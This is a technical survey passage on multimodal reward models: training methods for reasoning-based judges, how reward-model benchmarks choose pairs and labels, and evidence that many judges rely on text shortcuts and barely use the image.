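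Sampling the model's reasoning 15 times and taking its most common pick raised accuracy from 71.9% to 76.5%. Zhang and colleagues also report that at least one of the 15 samples was right for nearly every pair. Random guessing between two options would do the same for more than 99.99% of pairs, so this result is weak evidence for their view that the model could learn to classify all pairs correctly.

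### Learning from correct attempts, then from mistakes

UnifiedReward is a reward model that judges generated images and videos as well as answers about them, with at most a short justification. Its successor, UnifiedReward-Think, reasons at length. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, trained it in three stages:

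- It imitates GPT-4o's reasoning on a small set of comparisons between generated images, mainly to learn the format.
- It judges a large set of pairs covering all its tasks, and trains on its own reasoning wherever the pick was correct.
- It goes through reinforcement learning on the pairs it got wrong.

The last stage uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several judgments of the same pair. Each judgment's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the model judges the mug pair eight times and picks the labelled answer six times. Each correct judgment then has an advantage of about 0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73, so training makes correct judgments more likely and wrong ones less likely. If all eight picks agree, every advantage is zero and the pair provides no training signal, so pairs the model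 finds easy are of little use at this stage.

It is unclear how much the long reasoning adds. In *Learning What Matters*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested UnifiedReward and UnifiedReward-Think on VL-RewardBench, where they averaged 66.6% and 71.8% over the benchmark's categories. Nearly all of the gain was on hallucination pairs (58.6% to 72.5%). The MSRL paper lists 70.8% and 72.2% for the same two models, a gain of only 1.4 points.

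### Starting with text

Reinforcement learning needs many labelled preference pairs, and pairs with images are scarce. MSRL (March 2026) therefore does most of its training on text. Wang and colleagues first trained InternVL3.5 to imitate 40,000 text judgments that included reasons, then used reinforcement learning on 400,000 text-only preference pairs. They kept the parts of the model that process images frozen.

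The second stage prepares the model for images. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5 replace each picture with a caption in about 20,000 pairs about images and videos. The model continued reinforcement learning on these, with some of the earlier text pairs mixed in so that it wouldn't forget them. It also got a small bonus of 0.2 for naming the type of task correctly. But a caption can leave out the fact that decides a pair. If it reads "mugs on a wooden table", the model can't tell whether the answer "Three" is right and can only guess the label.

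Next, the model learned to give the same judgments from the image. The caption-trained version judged each pair several times, and Wang and colleagues kept the reasoning from the most confident judgment that agreed with the majority. The model then learned to write the caption, followed by that reasoning, when shown the image and the answers to compare. The third stage was reinforcement learning on about 20,000 pairs, 8,000 of them about understanding images, with the original images and videos.

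The table shows what happened to the 8-billion-parameter model when they left out a step.

| Training | Mean accuracy on VL-RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Text verdict without reasons, multimodal pairs only | 66.6% |
| MSRL without the text stage | 68.8% |
| MSRL without the final stage on images | 72.6% |
| MSRL without learning to caption and reason from the picture | 73.4% |
| MSRL without reinforcement learning on captions | 74.3% |
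| Full MSRL | 75.9% |

On Multimodal RewardBench, the full MSRL method raised accuracy from 76.2% to 80.5%. The text stage mattered most, even though the benchmark is about images. The gain doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because MSRL also trained on 440,000 text examples that weren't used for the baseline. Without the text stage, MSRL scored only 2.2 points above the baseline, which is a better guide to what reasoning and reinforcement learning add on multimodal pairs alone.

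MSRL improved the 8-billion-parameter model by 3.7 points on hallucination and 18.2 on general pairs, but improved the 4-billion-parameter model by 15.1 and 5.8. Scalar models trained on text pairs did poorly on hallucination, which would suggest that MSRL should help least there, but only the larger model fits that pattern. The captions and images in the later stages may explain some of these results, but not why the two sizes differ so much.

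### Training on the pairs the model is sure about

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Guided Data-Efficient Training for Multimodal Reasoning Reward Models*, took the opposite approach and used less data. They started from the 17,000 or so hard pairs that R1-Reward used for reinforcement learning and tried to remove the ambiguous and mislabelled ones. Their measure is the entropy of the model's pick after it has written its reasoning:

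$$e = -\sum_{k} p_k \log p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability that the model writes word $k$ as its pick. If the model gives A 98% and B 2%, the entropy is about 0.10. At 50% each, it is 0.69. On 80,000 preference pairs, the model's accuracy fell as entropy rose, so high entropy suggests that a pair is hard or its label is doubtful. Calculating entropy requires no label.

They kept the 2,500 pairs with the lowest entropy and trained on them in order of increasing entropy in every pass. Their reward resembles R1-Reward's but is stricter when a correct pick contradicts the reasoning, giving 1.0 instead of 1.5.

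| Reinforcement learning on | Reasoning | Hallucination | General | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pairs (imitation only) | 63.7% | 74.2% | 58.6% | 69.3% |
| All 17,000 pairs | 68.8% | 76.5% | 54.7% | 71.4% |
| 2,500 lowest-entropy pairs, unsorted | 84.5% | 68.5% | 58.6% | 71.1% |
| The same 2,500, sorted | 88.3% | 76.5% | 60.2% | 77.2% |

Selecting pairs saves a lot of computation, since 15% of the data worked as well as all of it. The benefit of sorting is harder to believe, because reordering the same pairs raised accuracy on hallucination by 8 points, and the final score on reasoning is higher than the 86.7% that the MSRL paper reports for Gemini 3 Pro, a far larger model. I would repeat the experiment before treating the result as a rule for ordering data.

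Low entropy also doesn't guarantee a correct label or judgment. A model that confidently counts four mugs has low entropy on the mug pair, so the filter keeps the pair whichever answer the label favours.

### Scoring only the qualities that matter

VL-MDR, the reward model that Chen and colleagues propose, tries to make a judgment readable without writing any text. It has 21 named dimensions of quality, such as object counting, object location and harmful content. From the image and question alone, it picks the three most relevant dimensions and gives each a weight $\alpha_k$. It then scores the answer on each one and adds up the results:

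$$r(v, q, a) = \sum_{k \in \text{top 3}} \alpha_k\, \sigma(s_k)$$

For the mug question, it might pick counting, location and attributes, with weights of 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15. If "Three" scores 0.95, 0.6 and 0.5 on these, its total is about 0.80. If the four-mug answer scores 0.1, 0.7 and 0.8, its total is about 0.36. The extra detail raises its total, but the weight on counting limits how much.

To get labels for each dimension, Chen and colleagues had three large VLMs judge 414,000 pairs from seven datasets. They kept the 321,000 pairs on which all three VLMs agreed with the original preference. This filter removes many wrong labels, but also pairs where people noticed an error that the VLMs missed.

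In an ablation with 200,000 pairs, a plain scalar model scored 64.6% on VL-RewardBench. A model trained on all 21 dimensions that used all of them for every question scored 69.8%, and one that picked three scored 70.8%. Most of the gain therefore comes from having the dimensions, and choosing among them adds about one point. The final model, trained on all the data, scored 73.1%.

### Accuracy, cost and the order of the answers

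On equal data, models that reason before choosing have usually beaten scalar ones, but the size of the lead depends on the scalar model's quality. On VL-RewardBench, R1-Reward's scalar baseline scored 56.4% and VL-MDR's scored 64.6%. In the BaseReward experiments, a scalar model with the same starting VLM and about as many pairs, though from other datasets, scored 76.5%. These three scalar models differ by up to 20 points, more than the 15.5 points between R1-Reward and its baseline. The final BaseReward model scored 82.2%, higher than every other model in this section.

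Multimodal RewardBench gives the opposite result. R1-Reward scored 82.2% and the entropy-guided model 84.3%, while the BaseReward team's Qwen-based scalar model scored 72.6%. R1-Reward scored much higher than VL-MDR on coding (79.6% against 45.2%), where step-by-step reasoning should help. But it also led 99.6% to 51.2% on safety, where answer length largely determines the result, so part of its overall lead may have little to do with reasoning.

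Writing a judgment takes a reward model time. Chen and colleagues timed several 7-billion-parameter reward models on VL-RewardBench with a single H20 GPU. The table shows their totals converted to seconds per pair.

| Reward model | Output | Seconds per pair | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-VL Reward | One score per answer | 0.62 | 68.8% |
| VL-MDR | Three weighted scores per answer | 0.63 | 71.8% |
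| UnifiedReward | Verdict with little or no reasoning | 1.15 | 66.6% |
| UnifiedReward-Think | Long reasoning, then a verdict | 1.50 | 71.8% |

A factor of 2.4 is practical for labelling a dataset once, but the factor grows quickly with voting and with the number of answers. Voting over 15 samples requires generating up to 15 times as much text. To rank five answers, a scalar model scores each one once, whereas Xiong and colleagues had LLaVA-Critic compare every pair in both orders, which takes 20 judgments.

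They used both orders because a model that reads two answers together may favour one position. A scalar model that scores each answer separately can't have this bias, and neither can the critique-then-score model. For R1-Reward, Zhang and colleagues balanced the training data so that the better answer came first half the time. This removes any benefit from always choosing the same position, but the model's verdict on a particular pair can still change when the answers are swapped. Chen and colleagues name position bias as a weakness of written judgments but don't measure it.

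### Do the reasons cause the verdict?

A written judgment is easier to inspect than a score. In one example from R1-Reward, two answers both correctly add up the visitors in a table, and the model prefers the second because its explanation is more detailed. A developer can tell from the judgment that correctness didn't decide the preference, provided the text reflects how the model reached its verdict.

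The best evidence that a written critique can affect the score comes from the MM-RLHF reward model. Replacing the model's own critiques with human ones, with no other change, raised accuracy from 85% to 93%. This effect is partly by design, because the scoring head takes the critique as input and learned from critiques that were always right.

The evidence is weaker for models that reason and then pick. R1-Reward's early mismatches show that a model can pick the labelled answer after arguing for the other one. The consistency reward discourages this, but a model could also satisfy it by settling on an answer first and then writing reasons to fit. Wang and colleagues report that UnifiedReward-Think still beats earlier reward models when it skips the reasoning. They take this to mean that the model has absorbed the reasoning, but it also means that the model doesn't need the written text to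 reach many of its correct verdicts.

In an example from the MSRL paper, the model's reasons match its verdict but are still poor. The question is what protects a building from the people outside, and both answers name a barrier. The model's caption calls the building historic, but its feedback criticises answer B's mention of historic significance as unsupported by the image. The model then prefers answer A for "avoiding unnecessary assumptions", even though it wrote that A speculates about construction work. A consistency check like R1-Reward's would pass this judgment, because the reasoning and the verdict both favour A.

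A more direct test would be to edit the model's reasoning and see whether its verdict changes. If the model has written that the photo shows three mugs, a researcher could change "three" to "four" and let it continue. If the verdict depends on the reasoning, the model should now prefer the answer "Four" to "Three".

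## Testing reward models against human labels

Researchers compare reward models by counting how often the models' choices match labels that people have written or checked. The scores are hard to interpret because they also depend on which pairs of answers a benchmark's builders kept and what its labels mean. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, matches 74% of the labels on one of the five main benchmarks and 52% on another.

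### How the test works

For each labelled pair, the model picks one of the two answers, so random guessing gives a pairwise accuracy of 50%. If the model may also declare a tie, random guessing is right a third of the time. *MLLM-as-a-Judge* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reported an accuracy for GPT-4V of 63.6% with ties and 77.3% without.

Benchmark builders handle position bias differently in judges that read both answers together. Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025), in *Multimodal RewardBench*, shuffled the two answers once, when they built the test. Li, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *VL-RewardBench*, had each judge decide every pair five times, with the answers in random order, and took the majority verdict. Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, showed every pair in both orders and counted the two verdicts separately.

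A judge that always picks the first answer scores about 50% under all three rules. One that decides 70% of pairs correctly on their content and picks by position on the rest scores about 85%. A stricter rule, which counts a pair only if both verdicts are right, would give it 70%. On average, testing both orders gives the same score as testing a single random order. Its benefit is less noise, rather than the penalty for position bias that Hu and colleagues describe.

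Majority voting can raise or lower a judge's score because it favours whichever answer the judge picks more often. If a judge picks the labelled answer 60% of the time on some pair, the majority of five verdicts is right 68% of the time, but at 40% the majority is right only 32% of the time. On VL-RewardBench, GPT-4o improved from 60.3% with one verdict to 62.7% with seven. Qwen2-VL-72B and Molmo-72B, which were wrong on most pairs, lost 1.7 and 2.6 points between one verdict and five. Li and colleagues suggest that voting may not transfer well from text to images, but this effect alone could explain the losses.

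### Overall accuracy and the category average

VL-RewardBench has 183 general pairs, 749 about hallucination and 318 about reasoning. (The public release has three fewer in total.) With $n_c$ pairs and accuracy $a_c$ in category $c$, and $C$ categories, there are two ways to summarise the results:

$$\text{overall} = \frac{\sum_c n_c\, a_c}{\sum_c n_c} \qquad\qquad \text{category average} = \frac{1}{C} \sum_c a_c$$

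GPT-4o scored 65.8% overall but 62.4% when averaged across categories, because it did worst on the general pairs, the smallest category. In the category average, one general pair counts about four times as much as one hallucination pair.

The choice of measure can change which model is ahead. In the results that Chen and colleagues published with VL-MDR in April 2026, Skywork-VL Reward leads UnifiedReward-Think by 1.5 points in overall accuracy (73.0% to 71.5%) but trails it by 3 points on the category average (68.8% to 71.8%). VL-RewardBench recommends the average, which stops a model from doing well mainly by spotting hallucinations. However, the average is noisier, with a margin of error of about 3.2 points at GPT-4o's level, compared with 2.6 for overall accuracy, so both of these leads could be due to chance.

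For MM-RLHF-RewardBench, Zhang and colleagues added a stricter measure, which gives credit for a question only if the model orders every pair of answers correctly. It lowers GPT-4o's score from 74% to 50% and their own reward model's from 85% to 67%. This measure is closer to what a developer needs when ranking several answers, but the published fractions imply that the test has only 46 questions, so the margin of error on GPT-4o's 50% is about 14 points.

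### Where the pairs and labels come from

| Benchmark | Source of the answers | How the builders chose pairs | Source of the labels | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLLM-as-a-Judge (2024) | Six VLMs, on questions from 14 datasets | Dropped refusals and very short answers | Six of the authors | About 8,000 |
| VL-RewardBench (2024) | Five preference datasets, plus new answers to exam and maths questions | Mostly pairs that four small judges all got wrong | Existing or GPT-4o labels, which people checked | 1,250 |
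| Multimodal RewardBench (2025) | Mostly six VLMs, plus short answers from existing tests | For exam and maths questions, one right and one wrong answer from the same model | Experts or known answers | 5,211 |
| MM-RLHF-RewardBench (2025) | The MM-RLHF dataset | Random sample | The MM-RLHF annotators | 170 |
| Multimodal RewardBench 2, reasoning part (2026) | Newer VLMs and agents | Hard questions from six existing tests | Known answers and three annotators | 1,000 |

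MLLM-as-a-Judge was the first of these and has the broadest set of tasks. Chen and colleagues collected about 17,000 answers to 4,414 questions and instructions. They had judges score single answers from 1 to 5, compare pairs and rank whole sets. They told the labellers to ignore an answer's length, its position and the name of the model.

When GPT-4V scored answers one at a time, its scores had a correlation of only 0.49 with human scores, and Gemini gave most answers about a 4. The pairwise results were better, probably in part because a judge can use the scale differently from people and still pick the same answer in a pair. The later benchmarks in the table all use pairs.

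MM-RLHF-RewardBench is the smallest of the benchmarks, and it favours models trained on MM-RLHF because they learned from the same annotators' labels and the same VLMs' answers.

### Pairs that small judges got wrong

Li and colleagues designed VL-RewardBench to be hard. They took general and hallucination preference pairs from VLFeedback, WildVision, POVID, RLAIF-V and RLHF-V, and had four open VLMs with 7 billion parameters judge each pair three times. They kept the 3,785 pairs on which every model's majority verdict contradicted the label, expecting these pairs to challenge larger models too.

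A filter that keeps only the pairs where all the small judges disagree with the label also raises the share of wrong labels. Suppose 5% of the labels in a collection are wrong, and the small judges all disagree with 5% of the correct labels and 60% of the wrong ones. Then 39% of the pairs that pass the filter have a wrong label, about eight times the original share.

People therefore had to check every pair. Three graduate students removed pairs with wrong labels, pairs in which both answers were wrong, and pairs whose answers differed only in style. Two others reviewed what was left. Only 932 of the 3,785 pairs remained. On a sample of 100, average agreement between two annotators (Cohen's kappa) was 0.70, with a range of 0.56 to 0.90. Even after this check, Zou and colleagues found wrong labels in the benchmark.

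The filter also explains why some models score far below chance. Qwen2-VL-7B, one of the four small judges used in the filter, got 19.1% of the hallucination pairs right. Reversing all its verdicts would give a score of 80.9%, well above GPT-4o's 67.6%. Small models that weren't part of the filter also did badly, from 22.4% for Phi-3.5-Vision to 41.1% for InternVL2-8B, so the pairs are hard for small models in general. But they aren't typical, since Gemini models scored above 95% on pairs the researchers drew at random with the same mix of tasks.

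The reasoning pairs didn't go through this filter. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered questions from MMMU-Pro, a test of college-level knowledge, and MathVerse, a maths test. The researchers paired answers whose word counts differed by less than 10%. GPT-4o then drafted the labels. People checked them against the known answers and kept 318 of the 1,204 pairs.

Checkers may be inclined to accept a draft label, which could favour GPT-4o when it is itself tested. GPT-4o scored 70.5% on these pairs, 6 points more than any other model. But the known answers determine most labels, so the draft matters mainly when both responses are correct and the label depends on which has the better reasoning.

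### Correct answers and preferred answers, tested separately

Multimodal RewardBench is the only one of the five that scores preference and correctness separately. Three experts judged pairs of long answers to general questions, deciding whether each answer was correct and which was better. If exactly one answer was correct, the pair went into the correctness category. If both were correct or both were wrong, it went into the preference category, with the answer the experts preferred as the chosen answer.

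All eight judges that Yasunaga and colleagues tested predicted preference labels better than correctness labels. GPT-4o matched 69.0% of the preference labels and 62.6% of the correctness labels, and the best score on correctness was 63.5%. The comparison isn't exact because the two categories contain different pairs, but it suggests that these judges were better at recognising what people like than at finding the answer with the mistake. Finding mistakes matters more if the goal is to train a model to answer correctly.

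This benchmark also counts a response as incorrect if it leaves out something major, even if everything it says is true of the image. In pilot rounds, all three experts agreed on correctness only 61% of the time. Agreement rose to 75% after the researchers told them to look for major errors and major omissions. Under these instructions, "This is a photo of a person" fails as a detailed caption although it is true.

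In each of the 1,200 VQA pairs, the chosen answer is the known answer from an existing test, and the rejected one is a wrong option or number that the researchers generated, so the labels don't depend on anyone's preference. For the mug photo, a pair might be "Three" and "Four." To judge it, a model only has to answer the question. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro both scored 87.2%, far above their results on long answers, where a wrong count may appear among several true and well-written sentences.

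For exam and maths questions, the researchers sampled ten responses from one model and paired one that had the right answer with one that had a wrong answer. Using a single model kept differences in style from revealing which response was correct. Experts then discarded about 40% of these pairs because the response with the right answer used faulty reasoning.

Multimodal RewardBench 2 has 1,000 pairs for each of four tasks, but three of the tasks involve generating images, and only the reasoning task tests judgments of answers about images. In that task, the chosen answers have the correct result and reasoning in which all three annotators found no major errors. The rejected answers have either a wrong result or a correct result with reasoning that all three annotators considered seriously flawed. Pairs with two correct results are useful because a judge can't identify the better response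 just by working out the answer.

Hu and colleagues report human accuracy above 90%. That figure comes from the generation tasks, where annotators agreed 95.6% of the time on the final pairs, excluding ties. The researchers had already removed about half of the pairs, including those on which annotators strongly disagreed or had no clear preference. People would agree less often on an unfiltered set, so the filtering explains part of the gap between judges and people.

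### Scores from 2024 to 2026

When VL-RewardBench appeared in 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro had the best category average, 62.5%, just ahead of GPT-4o. On Multimodal RewardBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro led in early 2025 with 72.0%. Scores have risen a lot since then. The table uses GPT-4o as a reference point because all four benchmarks have a result for it.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o (2024) | A later result |
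|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench, category average | 62.4% | 75.9%, MSRL with 8 billion parameters (March 2026) |
| Multimodal RewardBench | 71.5% | 84.3%, the entropy-guided reward model (2026) |
| MM-RLHF-RewardBench | 74% | 91.8%, BaseReward (2025) |
| Multimodal RewardBench 2, reasoning | 51.9% | 79.5%, Gemini 3 Pro (January 2026) |

Gemini 3 Pro scored between 74% and 80% on all four tasks of Multimodal RewardBench 2. On reasoning, it was well ahead of GPT-5 (70.2%), Gemini 2.5 Pro (66.6%) and the best open model, a Qwen3-VL with 30 billion parameters (57.3%). Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and newer models probably do better. In October 2026, Li and colleagues reported that their 32-billion-parameter reward model, trained on one-fact edits, scored 73.3% on Multimodal RewardBench.

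That last figure covers only 4,711 pairs, because the public release leaves out 500 pairs about hateful memes for licensing reasons. GPT-4o did badly on those pairs, and its score rises from 71.5% to 72.8% without them. The same model's score can therefore differ by more than a point between papers, depending on whether they include those pairs.

The test setup can greatly affect a model's score. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the starting point of many reward models, Chen and colleagues report 21.8% on VL-RewardBench's hallucination pairs, while the Skywork-VL Reward paper reports 42.0%. The prompt or the handling of ties may explain the difference. A reward model built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B appears to gain about 20 points more from its training if its developers use the lower baseline.

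Training on preferences seems to help much less on Multimodal RewardBench 2 than on VL-RewardBench. UnifiedReward's category average on VL-RewardBench is 66.6%, about 30 points above Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had no such training. On Multimodal RewardBench 2's reasoning pairs with text-only answers, UnifiedReward scored 55.1%, 1.4 points above Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Qwen3-VL-32B and GPT-5, which were only prompted to judge, scored 69.9% and 83.8% on these pairs. Hu and colleagues suggest that reward models trained on the output of older systems do poorly on answers from newer ones. Another possible reason is that VL-RewardBench's filter selected for particular mistakes, which training may quickly remove.

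### Other things that raise or lower a score

Li and colleagues found that 326 of the 1,247 public pairs in VL-RewardBench overlap with RLAIF-V, a common training dataset and one of the benchmark's sources. Models they had trained on RLAIF-V scored about 80% on these pairs, while models not trained on it scored 60% to 64%. The models trained on RLAIF-V had no lead on the other 921 pairs.

A gain of 16 to 20 points on a quarter of the benchmark adds 4 or 5 points to the overall score. When BaseReward's developers trained a model on RLAIF-V alone, it scored 92.4% on hallucination, but some of that score may come from having seen the test material. R1-Reward and VL-MDR also used RLAIF-V in training.

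The answers in a pair also differ in ways unrelated to quality. In the reasoning part of Multimodal RewardBench 2, some answers contain images, such as sketches made while solving the problem. Judges strongly favour answers with images. When only one answer had images, GPT-5 was right 88.2% of the time if that answer was better and 38.9% of the time if the text-only answer was better. The gap for Gemini 3 Pro was 17.9 points. GPT-4o's result on these pairs was close to what a judge would get by always choosing the answer with images. The same judges would get different scores if the benchmark had a different share of these pairs.

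A single category can reverse a ranking of reward models. In the bias category of Multimodal RewardBench, the questions are about things a photo can't show, such as whether a person is rich or poor, and the chosen answer is always "unclear". A model that consistently scores such answers higher or lower than the alternatives therefore gets nearly all of these pairs right or nearly all of them wrong. On the whole public benchmark, the one-fact-edit head on the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL beats the head on the 8-billion-parameter version by 70.8% to 65.9%. Without the bias and VQA categories, the larger model's head leads by 65.8% to 60.2%.

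Preferring longer answers helps a judge less on VL-RewardBench, because the chosen answers are longer than the rejected ones about as often as they are shorter. But a judge can still match a label without using the image, and an ordinary accuracy score doesn't show when this happens.

### Does a higher score mean better selection?

Developers mostly want a reward model that improves answers. Li and colleagues tested whether a judge's accuracy on VL-RewardBench predicts how much it does so. Qwen2-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B each wrote eight answers to every question in MMMU-Pro, and each of six judges picked the best answer by comparing pairs. Judges with higher accuracy on VL-RewardBench tended to produce larger gains, with a correlation of 0.946 for Qwen2-VL and 0.914 for LLaVA-OneVision. With GPT-4o as the judge, LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy rose from 35.7% to 52.5%.

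This is good evidence that the benchmark can separate weak judges from strong ones, but the correlation of 0.914 comes from only six judges, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 0.99. MMMU-Pro is also one of the sources of the benchmark's reasoning pairs, and a generally stronger VLM will tend to do well on both tests because it can solve more of the questions itself.

In a similar experiment, Hu and colleagues had seven judges pick the best of eight answers to each question through knockout tournaments. They tested reasoning on EMMA, which had not supplied any of their benchmark's pairs. When GPT-5 picked among GPT-4o's answers, accuracy on EMMA rose from 32% to 45%. The correlation between a judge's benchmark score and how well it selected answers was above 0.8 for every task and answering model.

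In October 2026, Li and colleagues found instead that the benchmark accuracy of their one-fact-edit heads didn't predict how much the heads helped when choosing among 16 answers. The head on the 8-billion-parameter model is ahead of the head on the 2-billion-parameter model in most benchmark categories. But on the 500 hard photo questions, with answers from the 8-billion-parameter model, it scored 74.0% and the head on the smaller model scored 77.6%. With answers from the 2-billion-parameter model, the head on the larger model did better, by 76.2% to 74.2%.

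Differences of 2 to 4 points on 500 questions could be chance. The head trained on the answering model's own mistakes is stronger evidence, because it chose captions best despite scoring lower on VL-RewardBench.

The results are compatible because the scores are spread differently. The 16 judges in the original VL-RewardBench study scored from 28% to 67% overall, and across a range that wide, a better score usually means a more capable model. The one-fact-edit heads have similar scores on VL-RewardBench, so what each one learned to detect can matter more than its total score. A benchmark is therefore a reasonable way to rule out a bad judge, but it works poorly for choosing between two good ones.

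Reward models with equal accuracy on pairs can also differ in selection because best-of-8 returns only the highest-scoring answer. Suppose a model writes four correct and four wrong answers to the mug question, which gives 16 pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. One reward model gives its highest score to a wrong answer but ranks the other seven correctly. Another gives its lowest score to a correct answer but ranks the other seven correctly. Each gets 12 of the 16 pairs right, or 75%, but best-of-8 returns a wrong answer with the first and a correct answer with the second.

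How much a reward model helps also depends on the answers it has to choose from. On MathVista (maths) and MMMU (college-level knowledge), taking the most common answer beat the one-fact-edit heads by 1.4 to 3.8 points. On the hard photo questions, the 8-billion-parameter model's most common answer was wrong about a third of the time, and the heads beat it by 7 to 11 points. No benchmark of fixed pairs can measure this effect, because it depends on how often the answering model repeats the same mistake.

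Li and colleagues therefore recommend testing a reward model on answers sampled from the answering model it will work with. This takes little effort for questions with known answers, such as counts. A tester can sample 16 answers to each of a few hundred questions, have each reward model choose one answer per question, and check the choices automatically. Long explanations have no answer key, so people would have to judge the selected answers.

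## Judges that barely use the image

Researchers test whether a reward model uses the image or only the wording of the answers by removing the image, swapping it for another, or editing it so that a different answer becomes correct.

### Training and testing without images

In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li and colleagues trained one reward model on each of three datasets (VLFeedback, POVID and RLHF-V) and tested each model on held-out pairs from all three. Every model was an 8-billion-parameter InternVL2 with a linear head, trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. The datasets were labelled differently (ratings by GPT-4V, injected errors and human corrections), but all three are meant to reward faithful and helpful answers. A model that has learned to check answers against images should therefore do well on all of them.

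| Trained on | Accuracy on VLFeedback | Accuracy on POVID | Accuracy on RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1% | 89.5% | 69.0% |
| POVID | 60.0% | 100.0% | 47.8% |
| RLHF-V | 67.5% | 75.0% | 87.0% |

The models averaged 91.4% on the dataset they had trained on and 68.1% on the other two. The POVID model got every pair right on its own dataset and did slightly worse than guessing on RLHF-V. The amount of training data explains little of this gap. When Li and colleagues cut VLFeedback from 79,000 training instructions to 3,000, the model's average on the other two datasets fell only from 79.3% to 78.8%.

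They then trained and tested the same kind of model without images. On familiar data, accuracy was 85.4% for VLFeedback, 99.5% for POVID and 85.5% for RLHF-V, on average 1.2 points lower than with images. The models trained with images barely used them either, since testing them without images lowered accuracy by only 2.8 points. POVID and RLHF-V each have 400 test instructions, so differences of a point or two on them may be due to chance.

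The RLHF-V result is the most surprising, because the dataset's annotators changed only the wrong words so that style wouldn't predict the label. In the version that Li and colleagues used, the corrected answer is longer in 67.8% of the training pairs, so length partly predicts the label. But when they balanced the lengths in the test sets, the text-only models lost only a little accuracy. A text-only model may also learn which claims VLMs tend to make up, and editing would not easily remove that pattern.

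### The shortcut in POVID

GPT-4V made POVID's rejected answers by inserting text that often describes things the question didn't ask about. A reward model can therefore fit the data by giving low scores to irrelevant description, whether or not it is true. When Li and colleagues slightly reworded both answers in one test pair, the reward model and the text-only model both stopped giving the correct answer a higher score.

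For the mug photo, this shortcut could favour "Four" over the correct answer, "Three, on a wooden table", because the correct answer mentions a table that nobody asked about. A model that learns from POVID to mark down extra text will also often be wrong on RLHF-V and VLFeedback. The chosen answer is the longer one in only 31.5% of POVID's pairs, but in most pairs in the other two datasets (59.8% in VLFeedback).

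To measure how much such patterns matter on unfamiliar data, Li and colleagues used the text-only model to split each test set in two. They then compared the ordinary reward model's accuracy on the two parts:

$$\text{degradation} = \text{Acc}_{\text{text-only model right}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{text-only model wrong}}$$

Suppose the text-only model is right on 600 of 1,000 pairs. If the ordinary model is right on 85% of those and 45% of the other 400, its overall accuracy is 69% and the degradation is 40 points. Across the six combinations of training set and unfamiliar test set, the measured degradation ranged from 14.2 to 57.5 points and averaged 39.5.

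This is strong evidence that the two models rely on similar patterns, but shortcuts explain only part of the gap. Both models are likely to be marked wrong on any mislabeled pair, even if one of them uses the image perfectly. Pairs that are hard for other reasons also widen the gap.

### Giving more weight to pairs that need the image

Li and colleagues' remedy is to train a text-only model alongside the ordinary one and use its mistakes to choose which pairs matter most. If $\mathcal{L}$ is the ordinary model's Bradley-Terry loss on a pair and $\mathcal{L}_t$ is the text-only model's loss, the pair gets the weight

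$$w = \frac{\mathcal{L}_t}{\mathcal{L} + \mathcal{L}_t}$$

and the ordinary model trains on $w \cdot \mathcal{L}$. Suppose it gives the labelled answer "Three" a 69% chance of winning, for a loss of 0.37. If the text-only model prefers the longer four-mug answer and gives "Three" only 31%, its loss is 1.17 and the weight is 0.76. If the wording had given the answer away and the text-only model had been 95% sure of "Three", its loss would be 0.05 and the weight 0.12. Training then concentrates on pairs that the text can't settle. The text-only model is no longer needed afterwards, so scoring new answers costs nothing extra.

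The weight doesn't distinguish pairs that need the image from pairs with wrong labels. If both models give a wrong label a very low probability, their losses are similar and the weight is about 0.5, compared with 0.12 for a pair that is easy to judge from the text. The method therefore depends on reasonably clean labels.

Reweighting raised average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets from 68.1% to 78.5%, but lowered accuracy on familiar data from 91.4% to 90.2%. It reduced the degradation in all six combinations. Smaller models gained less on unfamiliar data, 6.4 points with 2 billion parameters and 6.8 points with 4 billion. Giving the ordinary reward model a more detailed view of each image also helped somewhat, but raising the limit from 6 sub-images to 12 barely reduced the degradation.

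Li and colleagues also used the reward models to pick the best of 64 answers from InternVL2-8B. GPT-4o graded the chosen answers on three tests of open-ended questions. For MMHal-Bench, it also received the image.

| Reward model | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no selection) | 43.4 | 73.3 | 3.26 |
| VLFeedback, ordinary | 49.0 | 80.5 | 3.70 |
| VLFeedback, reweighted | 50.2 | 84.7 | 3.74 |
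| POVID, ordinary | 46.7 | 69.6 | 3.43 |
| POVID, reweighted | 47.3 | 73.8 | 3.71 |
| RLHF-V, ordinary | 39.9 | 73.1 | 3.55 |
| RLHF-V, reweighted | 44.5 | 79.6 | 3.61 |

Reweighting helped in all nine comparisons. Without it, selection sometimes lowered scores, by 3.5 points on MM-Vet with the RLHF-V model and by 3.7 on LLaVA-Bench with the POVID model. However, these scores are only as reliable as GPT-4o's judgment, and GPT-4o also makes limited use of images as a judge.

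### Prompted judges without the image

Zou and colleagues tested VLMs that were prompted to compare two answers but not trained on preference pairs. They measured accuracy against human labels with and without the image, and called the difference the image reliance score.

| Judge | MLLM-as-a-Judge, with image | Without | VL-RewardBench, with image | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.5% | 65.5% | 61.1% | 57.9% |
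| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.9% | 64.9% | 56.3% | 53.7% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 65.3% | 62.5% | 59.5% | 55.4% |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 59.0% | 60.0% | 48.8% | 46.3% |

Seeing the image raises GPT-4o's accuracy by about 1 point on MLLM-as-a-Judge and 3 points on VL-RewardBench. LLaVA-1.6 is slightly more accurate on MLLM-as-a-Judge without the image.

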